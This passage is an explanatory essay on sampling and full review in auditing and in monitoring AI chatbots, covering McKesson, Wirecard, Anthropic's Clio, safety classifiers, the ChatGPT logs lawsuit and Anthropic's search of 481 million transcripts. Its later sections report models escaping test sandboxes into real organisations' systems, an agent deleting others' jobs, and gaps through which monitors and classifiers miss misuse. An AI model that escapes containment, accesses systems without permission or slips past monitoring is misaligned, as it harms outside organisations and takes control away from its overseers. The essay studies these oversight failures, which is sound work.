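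In the late 1950s Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm now called Deloitte, began looking for a method without this flaw. He wanted every error-free sample of a given size to support the same conclusion. He developed one with Frederick Stephan, a Princeton statistician, and described it to the American Statistical Association in 1963. The method, now called monetary-unit sampling, treats each dollar in the account as a separate item that the auditor might select.

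### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Suppose customers owe a company $10 million according to its books. The auditor will tolerate an overstatement of up to $300,000, wants 95 percent confidence and expects to find no errors. The sample size is

Sample size = book value × 3 ÷ tolerable misstatement = $10,000,000 × 3 ÷ $300,000 = 100

The factor 3 comes from the rule of three. If $300,000 of the $10 million is false, a random sample of 100 dollars has only about a 5 percent chance of containing no false dollars.

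To spread the 100 dollars through the account, the auditor divides $10 million by 100 to get an interval of $100,000. The auditor then lists the invoices with a running total, picks a random starting point within the first $100,000, and selects every hundred-thousandth dollar after it. Nobody can check a single dollar, so the auditor checks the whole invoice in which it falls. With a starting point of $37,000, the selection would begin like this:

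| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Selected dollar it contains | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $20,000 | None | 20% |
| B | $45,000 | $65,000 | 37,000th | 45% |
| C | $8,000 | $73,000 | None | 8% |
| D | $130,000 | $203,000 | 137,000th | 100% |
| E | $50,000 | $253,000 | 237,000th | 50% |
| F | $60,000 | $313,000 | None | 60% |

An invoice's chance of selection is its amount divided by the interval, so any invoice of $100,000 or more is certain to be selected, wherever the auditor starts.

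If all the selected invoices are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the account is overstated by no more than $300,000. This assumes that no invoice is overstated by more than its recorded amount.

How much an error raises the limit depends on the share of the invoice that is wrong, called the tainting. If the customer on invoice E owes $40,000 rather than $50,000, the tainting is 20 percent. The auditor's best estimate of the total error is then 20 percent of one interval, or $20,000, but the upper limit rises from $300,000 to about $335,000. If invoice E were entirely false, the limit would be about $474,000. Both limits exceed the error the auditor was willing to tolerate, so the auditor would have to test more invoices or ask the company to correct its books.

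A plan that allows for no errors will therefore often fail if small mistakes are common. The National Academies cite a study of 55 sets of customer accounts. In the median set, 4 percent of the dollars belonged to items with some error, so a sample of 100 dollars would include four from such items on average. The researchers chose accounts with many errors, so a typical account probably has fewer, but auditors who expect mistakes start with a larger sample.

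### What the sample is likely to catch

Monetary-unit sampling is designed to catch a false total, however someone has divided it among invoices. The table below compares it with drawing 100 invoices at random from the same account, assuming the account has 5,000 invoices and the false ones are scattered at random.

| False invoices | Total false | Chance that sampling dollars selects any | Chance that sampling invoices selects any |
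|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of $60,000 | $300,000 | 99% | 10% |
| 15 of $20,000 | $300,000 | 96% | 26% |
| 300 of $1,000 | $300,000 | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 of $20,000 | $20,000 | 20% | 2% |

Sampling dollars works well for the first three rows because each involves a material amount. The sample will probably miss the single false invoice for $20,000, which is acceptable under this method. To have a 95 percent chance of selecting that invoice, the auditor would need an interval of about $21,000 and a sample of 475.

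A small payment can still matter a great deal. If the $20,000 was a bribe to an official, it might lead to a prosecution that costs the company far more than $300,000. Auditors consider an item's nature as well as its size, but a method that picks items by size is unlikely to pick a small item, even a critical one.

The method is also poor at finding amounts that are too low. If a company owes a supplier $500,000 but records only $5,000, that entry has a 5 percent chance of being selected in the example. If the company leaves the debt out, there is no entry to select. The studies the National Academies reviewed found that errors in customers' debts were mostly overstatements, while errors in what companies owed tended to be understatements. For debts owed to suppliers, an auditor can start from other records, such as payments made just after the year end, and check whether the company had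 recorded the debts those payments settled.

In all these calculations, "selected" means only that the auditor looks at the invoice. The McKesson auditors looked at plenty of false ones.

### Running software over the whole ledger

With software, auditors no longer need to choose a few entries to test. In a 1998 letter to the Journal of Accountancy, Charles Chazen objected to an article that recommended testing all of a client's data. He feared that this would raise expectations of an audit to an unacceptable level, and pointed out that the standard audit report promised examination only "on a test basis". His concern about expectations was reasonable, because investors may find it harder to accept that an auditor missed a fraud after running every transaction through a program.

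The simplest way to test every transaction is to match records that should agree. When a company buys goods, it should have an order, a record of the delivery, and a supplier's invoice or payment. Suppose it orders 100 chairs at $50 each, its warehouse records 90, and it pays for all 100. A program that compares these records flags the $500 difference. For sales, the program can match each customer's order with a dispatch record and a payment received. A sale with no matching dispatch record or payment may be fictitious, or somebody may have mistyped its delivery number.

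Auditors test journal entries for signs that someone has altered the accounts directly. Most entries in a modern ledger come from routine systems such as the tills or the payroll, but accountants also enter some by hand, for instance to correct an error. An auditor can ask for every manual entry that raised revenue in the last three days of the year, or every entry by a senior executive who doesn't normally make any. International and American standards require these tests because managers can use journal entries to override a company's controls.

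These tests follow rules that someone has written in advance. An anomaly score instead measures how unusual an entry is compared with the others. For a simple version, suppose a million entries increase revenue. In 990,000 of them the matching entry increases cash or what customers owe, and in 40 it increases the value of the company's equipment. The score could be

Score = log₁₀ (all entries ÷ entries with the same combination)

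The common combination scores about 0.004 and the rare one 4.4. Real tools use more complicated models and combine many features, such as the amount, time, person and accounts involved, but most are based on the idea that rare combinations deserve attention.

An unusual entry can be genuine, such as the sale of a company's headquarters, which might happen once in fifty years. Fraudulent entries can also be common enough to look normal. If invented sales make up half of a company's revenue and its staff record them the same way every month, a model trained on the ledger will classify them as ordinary business.

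### Five million entries, 25,000 flags

Testing every entry moves the shortage of human time to a later stage, when people review the flagged entries. If software tests five million entries and flags 0.5 percent of them, people have 25,000 to resolve. At 15 minutes each, that would take 6,250 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Spending all the hours of the McKesson audit on these flags would have allowed about 50 minutes for each.

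Most of that effort would go on entries that are not fraudulent. Suppose 50 of the five million are fraudulent and the software flags 40 of them. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is 0.16 percent, so an auditor would resolve about 625 flags for each fraud found. That assumes the auditor recognises the fraud, which becomes harder after reviewing several hundred flags caused by mistyped delivery numbers.

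An auditor can cut the number of flags in several ways, but each has a drawback. Flagging only the highest scores may drop some of the 40. Reviewing a random 100 of the 25,000 flags would return the audit to sampling, with only a 15 percent chance of including even one of the 40. Clearing flags in groups is often sensible. If 18,000 have the same cause, such as a warehouse that sent its records a day late, an auditor can confirm the cause and set them aside. But a false sale from that warehouse would be set aside too unless a further test separated it.

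Testing every entry is still useful. Software can check five million additions and prove that no invoice appears twice. Such testing is least useful on its own when the answer depends on facts outside the ledger, such as whether a customer exists.

### Whether the tools find more

One question about an audit tool is whether it does what its designers intended, for example whether it flags every order without a delivery record. A separate question is whether it helps auditors find more material misstatements.

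In its *Thematic Review* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, examined how the six largest British audit firms approve such tools. The firms were BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended and produced reliable results from the data it received. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. When the firms monitored use at all, they mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences.

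The firms answered the FRC's questions in spring 2024, so some may have begun measuring since. It is still surprising that they had not done so earlier, since they had routinely used software to test journal entries and revenue for several years. Without measuring, a firm could not tell from its own monitoring whether a tool caught more misstatements or only produced more flags. Measuring would be difficult because a firm never learns of some of the misstatements it misses. But a firm could at least add known errors to a copy of a ledger and count how many its teams found with and without the tool.

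The FRC also found that only two firms listed a tool's limitations in the forms they used to approve it, though others put them in training material. Some of the forms did not spell out that audit teams had to check that the data going into a tool was complete and accurate. Some older tools had never been through the formal approval process. The firms acknowledged that their processes might not cover the added risks of AI, such as how a model was trained and whether anyone can explain its results. They were planning changes, which the FRC urged them to make as soon as possible because auditors were already using AI tools.

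At that point the firms were using generative AI for chatbots and similar aids, not for gathering audit evidence. That has begun to change. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes 2026 FRC guidance on generative AI and agents, whose examples include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to test when a company should record revenue. A summary of board minutes, like an AI-written chronology in a lawsuit, is hard to test for omissions. Under the guidance, firms judge how much checking each tool needs and remain accountable for the result.

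### What the standards require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on sampling, AS 2315, applies when an auditor tests fewer than all the items in an account to draw a conclusion about the whole account. The auditor may use statistics or judgment to choose the sample. The International Standards on Auditing, which many other countries use, take a similar approach in ISA 530. If software tests every item, the auditor is no longer sampling but must still show that the test produced enough reliable evidence.

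In 2024 the PCAOB amended its rules on what it calls technology-assisted analysis, to reduce the risk that auditors who rely on it sign a report without enough evidence. Williams explained in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* that the project focused on areas where inspectors had found auditors breaking the existing rules or where auditors had asked how the rules applied. These areas included what an auditor must do about the items a test picks out, and the use of one procedure for more than one purpose. For example, an auditor might run a program to decide which sales look risky and then count the same run as proof that the other sales are sound.

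The amendments also cover information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor in electronic form (Federal Register, 2024). For example, a client might send its auditor a bank statement as a PDF. The client could have changed the statement before sending it, so the auditor has to consider whether it is reliable.

The SEC approved the amendments for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The first full years covered end in mid-December 2026, so at the start of that month auditors had not yet completed a full-year audit under the new rules. In July 2025, firms were still discussing how to apply the rules, and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, wrote to the PCAOB about their preparations. CAQ (2025) describes task forces on the new rules. The PCAOB has since issued a policy statement on the paragraph about outside information.

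More recent guidance has focused on how people use AI. In June 2025 the FRC set out what auditors should record in their files about tools that use AI. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, published guidance for auditors of financial statements. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the guidance advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI to prepare its accounts, and warns that AI can distort evidence and judgments without stronger controls and supervision. Jim Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job, according to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026).

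The FRC also warned in November that sharing AI-derived findings with the company being audited can threaten the auditor's objectivity and independence (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). An auditor who advises managers on their accounts may later have to judge the results of that advice. Detailed findings could also help a dishonest manager work out which entries the software tends to flag.

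### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the index of the country's leading shares. According to the European markets regulator ESMA, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing. It had claimed that a trustee was holding this money for it in escrow accounts. The money had supposedly come from partner firms in Asia that processed card payments for Wirecard. On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit.

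The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for almost a decade. Martin Wambach, a special investigator for the German parliament, later examined EY's work with a team that went through 90 gigabytes of data, including 40,000 emails. According to the Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, he found that the data used for the 2018 audit was not detailed enough to check individual transactions from the Asian partners. EY appeared to have confirmed the revenue only indirectly, through balance statements from the partners and the trustee.

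Software that tests whole ledgers might have flagged that gap, since there were no detailed transactions for it to match. If Wirecard had supplied them, they could have been forgeries too. A program that compares a false sale with a false payment and a false bank balance will find that they agree, as the McKesson auditors did when they compared invoices with shipping papers. Reading all the records instead of a sample would only have turned up more that agreed. An AI system that can falsify its own logs creates the same problem for anyone who reads them.

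EY came close to discovering the fraud at Wirecard in March 2016, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard's books at the time showed about €150 million with Citadelle, a trustee in Singapore. When EY asked Citadelle to confirm the balances, one of the trustee's directors replied in writing that it held "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries".

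EY asked Wirecard to explain. The head of accounting answered that the trustee, Citadelle, had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle sent one the same day. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive, told a Munich court that in later years he had forged bank statements and confirmations and passed them to Citadelle, which sent them to EY.

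EY had obtained evidence from outside Wirecard, and the first reply was correct. But EY mistakenly let Wirecard resolve the contradiction between that reply and its books. When an outsider's answer conflicts with a company's books, the company's explanation is itself in doubt, so the auditor needs another source that the company does not control.

The bank was the obvious source, but people with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion (*EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, carried by The Irish Times). Instead, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. Even if they did, an auditor who can't get reliable evidence for a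 large part of a company's cash can refuse to give the accounts a clean opinion.

A second accounting firm, KPMG, had trouble obtaining the same evidence. Wirecard's supervisory board hired it in October 2019 to investigate press reports that some of the company's customers and sales were fictitious. KPMG's *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020) records that after six months the firm still had no transaction data from the partners for 2016 to 2018, and no bank statements or bank confirmations for the escrow accounts. KPMG said that obtaining most of this evidence depended on the partners, who had not cooperated. Wirecard provided transaction data for December 2019 from its own newer system, but KPMG would not draw conclusions about earlier years from that month.

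EY says that the fraud deceived it and that its German auditors worked professionally and in good faith. Germany's audit watchdog fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, RTÉ reports. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, is on trial in Munich and denies wrongdoing. He says that the Asian business was real and that others stole its profits. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that the business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

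Outside evidence can also be false. McKesson's suppliers and Wirecard's trustee both confirmed things that did not exist. The reliability of such evidence depends on who chose the source and how the answer reached the auditor. An auditor who looks up a bank's address independently, writes to the bank there and receives the reply directly has much better evidence than one who receives a bank statement from the client. The auditor could also ask the trustee to move part of the money to an account at another bank, then check with that bank that it arrived. Conspirators could not pass this test with forged paperwork alone, but they could pass it if they had enough real money to cover a small transfer.

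## Conversations with chatbots: Anthropic's Clio and the 20 million ChatGPT logs

A company that runs a chatbot usually stores the conversations, so it doesn't have to ask a bank or a trustee what happened, but it still has to find a way to read them. OpenAI's latest official count of ChatGPT messages is more than 2.5 billion a day, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. The software vendor Elfsight notes that this count dates from mid-2025. Weekly users have since increased by more than 40 percent, so if each person still sends as many messages, the total is now over 3.5 billion a day. It may be higher, since OpenAI found that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

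Volume is only one obstacle to reading chatbot conversations. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describe three others in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Users share sensitive personal and business information, reviewing conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and publishing what people ask could help competitors. In response, the researchers had a language model read the conversations and show people only a summary of the patterns.

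### How Clio works

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Each answer is called a facet. Software computes simpler facets directly, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of a set number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats.
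3. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio groups the clusters into a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad headings above thousands of narrow ones.
5. Staff browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by other facets, such as language.

Suppose a user pastes a letter from her landlord and asks for help with a reply. The first model might record "help replying to a landlord about repairs" and leave out her name and address. Clio could then put the conversation in a cluster about rental disputes, under a broad heading for writing assistance.

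Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The models that write the facets and the cluster descriptions are instructed to omit private information. Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private details.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. That is a tiny fraction of what vendors charge for AI review in lawsuits, though their prices include other costs and profit.

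To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort because they wander between topics, while each test conversation was written to fit one. In a separate check of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio can leak private details despite its layered protections.

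### What the clusters revealed

In a random sample of a million Claude conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10 percent. Smaller clusters included dream interpretation and running games of Dungeons & Dragons.

Clio also found misuse that someone reading one conversation at a time would probably have missed. In one cluster of conversations, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and banned them. Another cluster came from accounts that used the same complicated prompt to start sexual role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude.

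When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off some of the privacy protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and can link results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results, and they can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

Anthropic has since used Clio for regular studies of how people use Claude at work. The first, in February 2025, began with about a million conversations from one week, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In 2026 the company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes projects by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each project covered about 250,000 conversations. The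 Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

That result depends on what Claude counted as consequential, and privacy rules prevented the Stanford researchers from reading the conversations to check. Normally, people would read a random sample to estimate how often the model's labels were wrong. The researchers instead tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat users tend to make more casual and creative requests.

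Badly worded questions can also produce reports of problems that don't exist. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none. Anthropic withheld all answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected this kind of error. It also edited or removed clusters covering 3 to 4 percent of the conversations in each study because the clusters described ways around Claude's safeguards. The outside researchers were free to publish unflattering results, but they relied on Anthropic both to supply the data and to read it.

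### How a rare conversation disappears

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and in five of them someone plans to sabotage a power station. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one of the five.

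If it does include one, k-means will probably put that conversation in the nearest large cluster, perhaps 400 questions about electrical engineering. If the model that names the cluster is given 50 of the 400, there is a one-in-eight chance that the plan is among them. Even if it is, the model is instructed to describe what the 400 have in common. If the conversation is unusual enough to form its own cluster, an ordinary run will drop that cluster as too small.

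Safety runs avoid that last step, and staff can improve the odds further by choosing which conversations Clio analyzes. Before the 2024 American elections, they used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on those. This helps only if someone has guessed where to look, as with the executives' emails in a price-fixing case.

Stronger privacy protections tend to make rare events harder to see. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify users from the clusters in the 2026 studies, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This is a sensible precaution for published research, but it will remove more of the unusual clusters. When Anthropic needed to find specific incidents, it searched 481 million transcripts by other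 means.

### Scoring every conversation

A classifier that scores every exchange doesn't require sampling or clustering. It can flag a single message or block an answer before the user sees it. Running a powerful model over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, followed by a more accurate one that uses more.

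Software can block messages without a human reader, but people have to check the messages it flags. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, people would have 250,000 false alarms to clear each day. At a minute each, that is full-time work for about 520 people. A second stage of screening can reduce the number, but it can also discard true alarms. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary on a safety report Anthropic published that August, notes that the second stage of the company's internal monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true ones.

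A classifier finds only the kinds of content its designers anticipated. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matches files against known images and so cannot detect new ones. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for new material. These figures don't measure how much the tools missed.

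Clio can help find such gaps. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations for harmful content and compared its ratings with the safety classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 percent of one cluster of "unconstrained" role-play. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal harm that both the model and the classifiers missed.

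Some misuse is also spread over many requests that look harmless individually. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, partly to detect such misuse. The change means less privacy for business customers who now have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data.

### The 133 million exchanges nobody screened

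A classifier misses conversations on any platform where it isn't running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors.

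The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so no flags reached the staff who would have reviewed them. A dashboard that counted flags would have shown none for these platforms, making them look safe. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic had kept the conversations, and it later used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message the contractors sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

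This is reasonable evidence that nothing obvious happened, but weaker evidence that nothing happened at all, because people read only 92 transcripts and relied on Sonnet 5 to flag whatever mattered. Reading another 3,000 exchanges at random would hardly have helped, since even if all of them were harmless, up to about 133,000 others could still have been harmful. The red-teaming conversations offer a better test because many contain the kind of request the model was meant to flag. The share of those requests that it flagged would give some idea of how many others it missed.

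Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi agrees that long interactions are more dangerous but argues that a single answer could matter if it solved the one problem holding someone back. Anthropic also concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely to exist, and it raised its assessment of the risk from its models to "low", from "very low" in February.

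A second failure in the same report shows why keeping the text matters. An employee whose use of Claude was neither logged nor monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but, according to ai.rud.is, can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

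### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

Anthropic could decide for itself how to examine its contractors' conversations, but OpenAI has had to argue in court over who may read those of its users. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on Times articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. The answer is relevant to OpenAI's main defence, fair use, which allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original.

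In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The publishers suing OpenAI had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Its duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

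The publishers asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared to involve the publishers' work. It said more than 99.99 percent of the 20 million had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of them after de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

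Wang reasoned that conversations without copied articles were also relevant, because they could help show whether ChatGPT's use of the articles was fair. The publishers also need these conversations to calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles. Under OpenAI's proposal, the publishers would have received only the conversations that OpenAI's search selected, much like the plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*.

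The judges thought three things protected users: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, de-identification would remove personal details, and a court order restricted who could see the rest. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT users had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. But they had not chosen to send them to the Times. De-identification may also leave some users recognisable, such as someone who describes a rare illness and a job in a small town.

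A tool like Clio would have exposed much less, since the publishers would have seen only totals and descriptions. But they would then have had to trust OpenAI's software to count the copying OpenAI was accused of. Showing them the conversations reduced some users' privacy but gave the publishers evidence they could check for themselves.

In July 2026, after the production, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They claim that OpenAI deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *Le New York Times accuse OpenAI d'avoir menti sur son incapacité technique* reports that they put the number of deleted logs in the billions. They also say that OpenAI hid existing samples of tens of millions of chats and made the data it did hand over unfit for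 analysis, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026).

OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). If the publishers are right about the tools, the episode would resemble the Minnesota case, in which the tobacco companies first denied having indexes to their own documents. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers, who now assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

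### What 20 million conversations can prove

The publishers' lawyers can't read 20 million conversations, so they also depend on software. A program can find word-for-word copying fairly easily by looking for long runs of words that appear in both an answer and an article. Close paraphrase is harder to define and to find. De-identification could also prevent matches, since a program that removes names from a chat might remove them from a copied news story too.

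If the search works, the sample can measure common behaviour precisely. The estimate for a use that accounts for half of all conversations would have a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. Even if only one conversation in 10,000 contained copied text, the sample would include about 2,000 such conversations, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percent of its value.

The table shows the chance that the sample includes at least one copy of a particular article, assuming the sample was drawn at random from 20 billion conversations.

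| Times ChatGPT reproduced the article | Chance with 20 million logs | Chance with 120 million logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.8% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

OpenAI was right that 20 million conversations were enough to estimate the overall rate of copying. The larger sample would only have narrowed the margin of error from about 4 percent of the estimate to about 2 percent. But it would have contained copies of many more individual articles. A sample with 2,000 examples of copying could include at most a few thousand of the 10.8 million works, unless ChatGPT copied many articles in single conversations.

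A large sample doesn't correct for missing records either. Suppose users or OpenAI deleted a tenth of the conversations, and copying was five times as common in the deleted conversations as in the rest. If the rate in the sample were 0.01 percent, the true rate would be 0.014 percent, well outside the sample's margin of error. The claims about deleted logs therefore matter even though the publishers have 20 million others.

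The sample is least useful for finding out what happened in one conversation. If a family alleges that ChatGPT gave their son dangerous advice on a particular night, the sample has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing that exchange, and de-identification would make the exchange hard to recognise. Their lawyers would need to ask for the son's account history, and OpenAI would need to have kept it.

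## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic needed to know whether its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had stored the transcripts and could read any of them, but it was hard to find the few relevant ones among hundreds of millions.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, prompted by the incident, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases.

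### The July search

Anthropic started with its cybersecurity tests, in which a model plays an attacker in a fictional setting and tries to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. At five minutes a run, one person would have needed almost six working years to review them. Anthropic began on a Thursday and by Friday had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

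The three incidents took place in six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the environment, knew about it.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had detected the activity, so waiting for a complaint would not have worked.

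Checking samples would probably have failed too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If the company had sampled one run in a hundred, the chance of including any of the six would have been about 6 percent.

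### The batch that the search missed

The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit evaluator that was preparing to investigate the incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the company had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent decides where to look, so that it could disclose any incidents quickly.

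That batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6. It also took place in a test built by Irregular, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The July search had therefore found three of the four incidents now known, a recall of 75 percent, and any undiscovered incidents would lower that figure.

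Anthropic's description suggests that the agent never opened the batch, not that it read the fourth transcript and misjudged it. Lawyers would call this a failure of collection rather than review. A validation sample drawn from the 141,006 runs would not have revealed it, because the sample would have come only from files the agent had already found. The Broiler Chicken protocol has the same limit.

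A better check would have been to compare the list of tests searched with a complete list of the tests Anthropic had run, much as CBS compared the Epstein release with an index from an earlier criminal case. Preparing files for an outsider seems to have accidentally provided a similar check.

### A cull, then a reader

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The search also covered transcripts from the tasks Anthropic uses to train its models, and logs of AI agents that other agents had started.

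The two searches can be laid out like document reviews in a lawsuit:

| | July search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | About 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work |
| Cull | Runs where Anthropic thought internet access was possible | Transcripts with signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million |
| Reader | An AI agent | Claude |
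| Validation | None reported | Finding the four known incidents again |

The first stage of the wider search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It excluded 98 percent of the transcripts, leaving 9.2 million for Claude to read. This was similar to keyword culling, but the target was easier to find than the one the BART paralegals had, because a web address has a standard form that a simple program can recognise.

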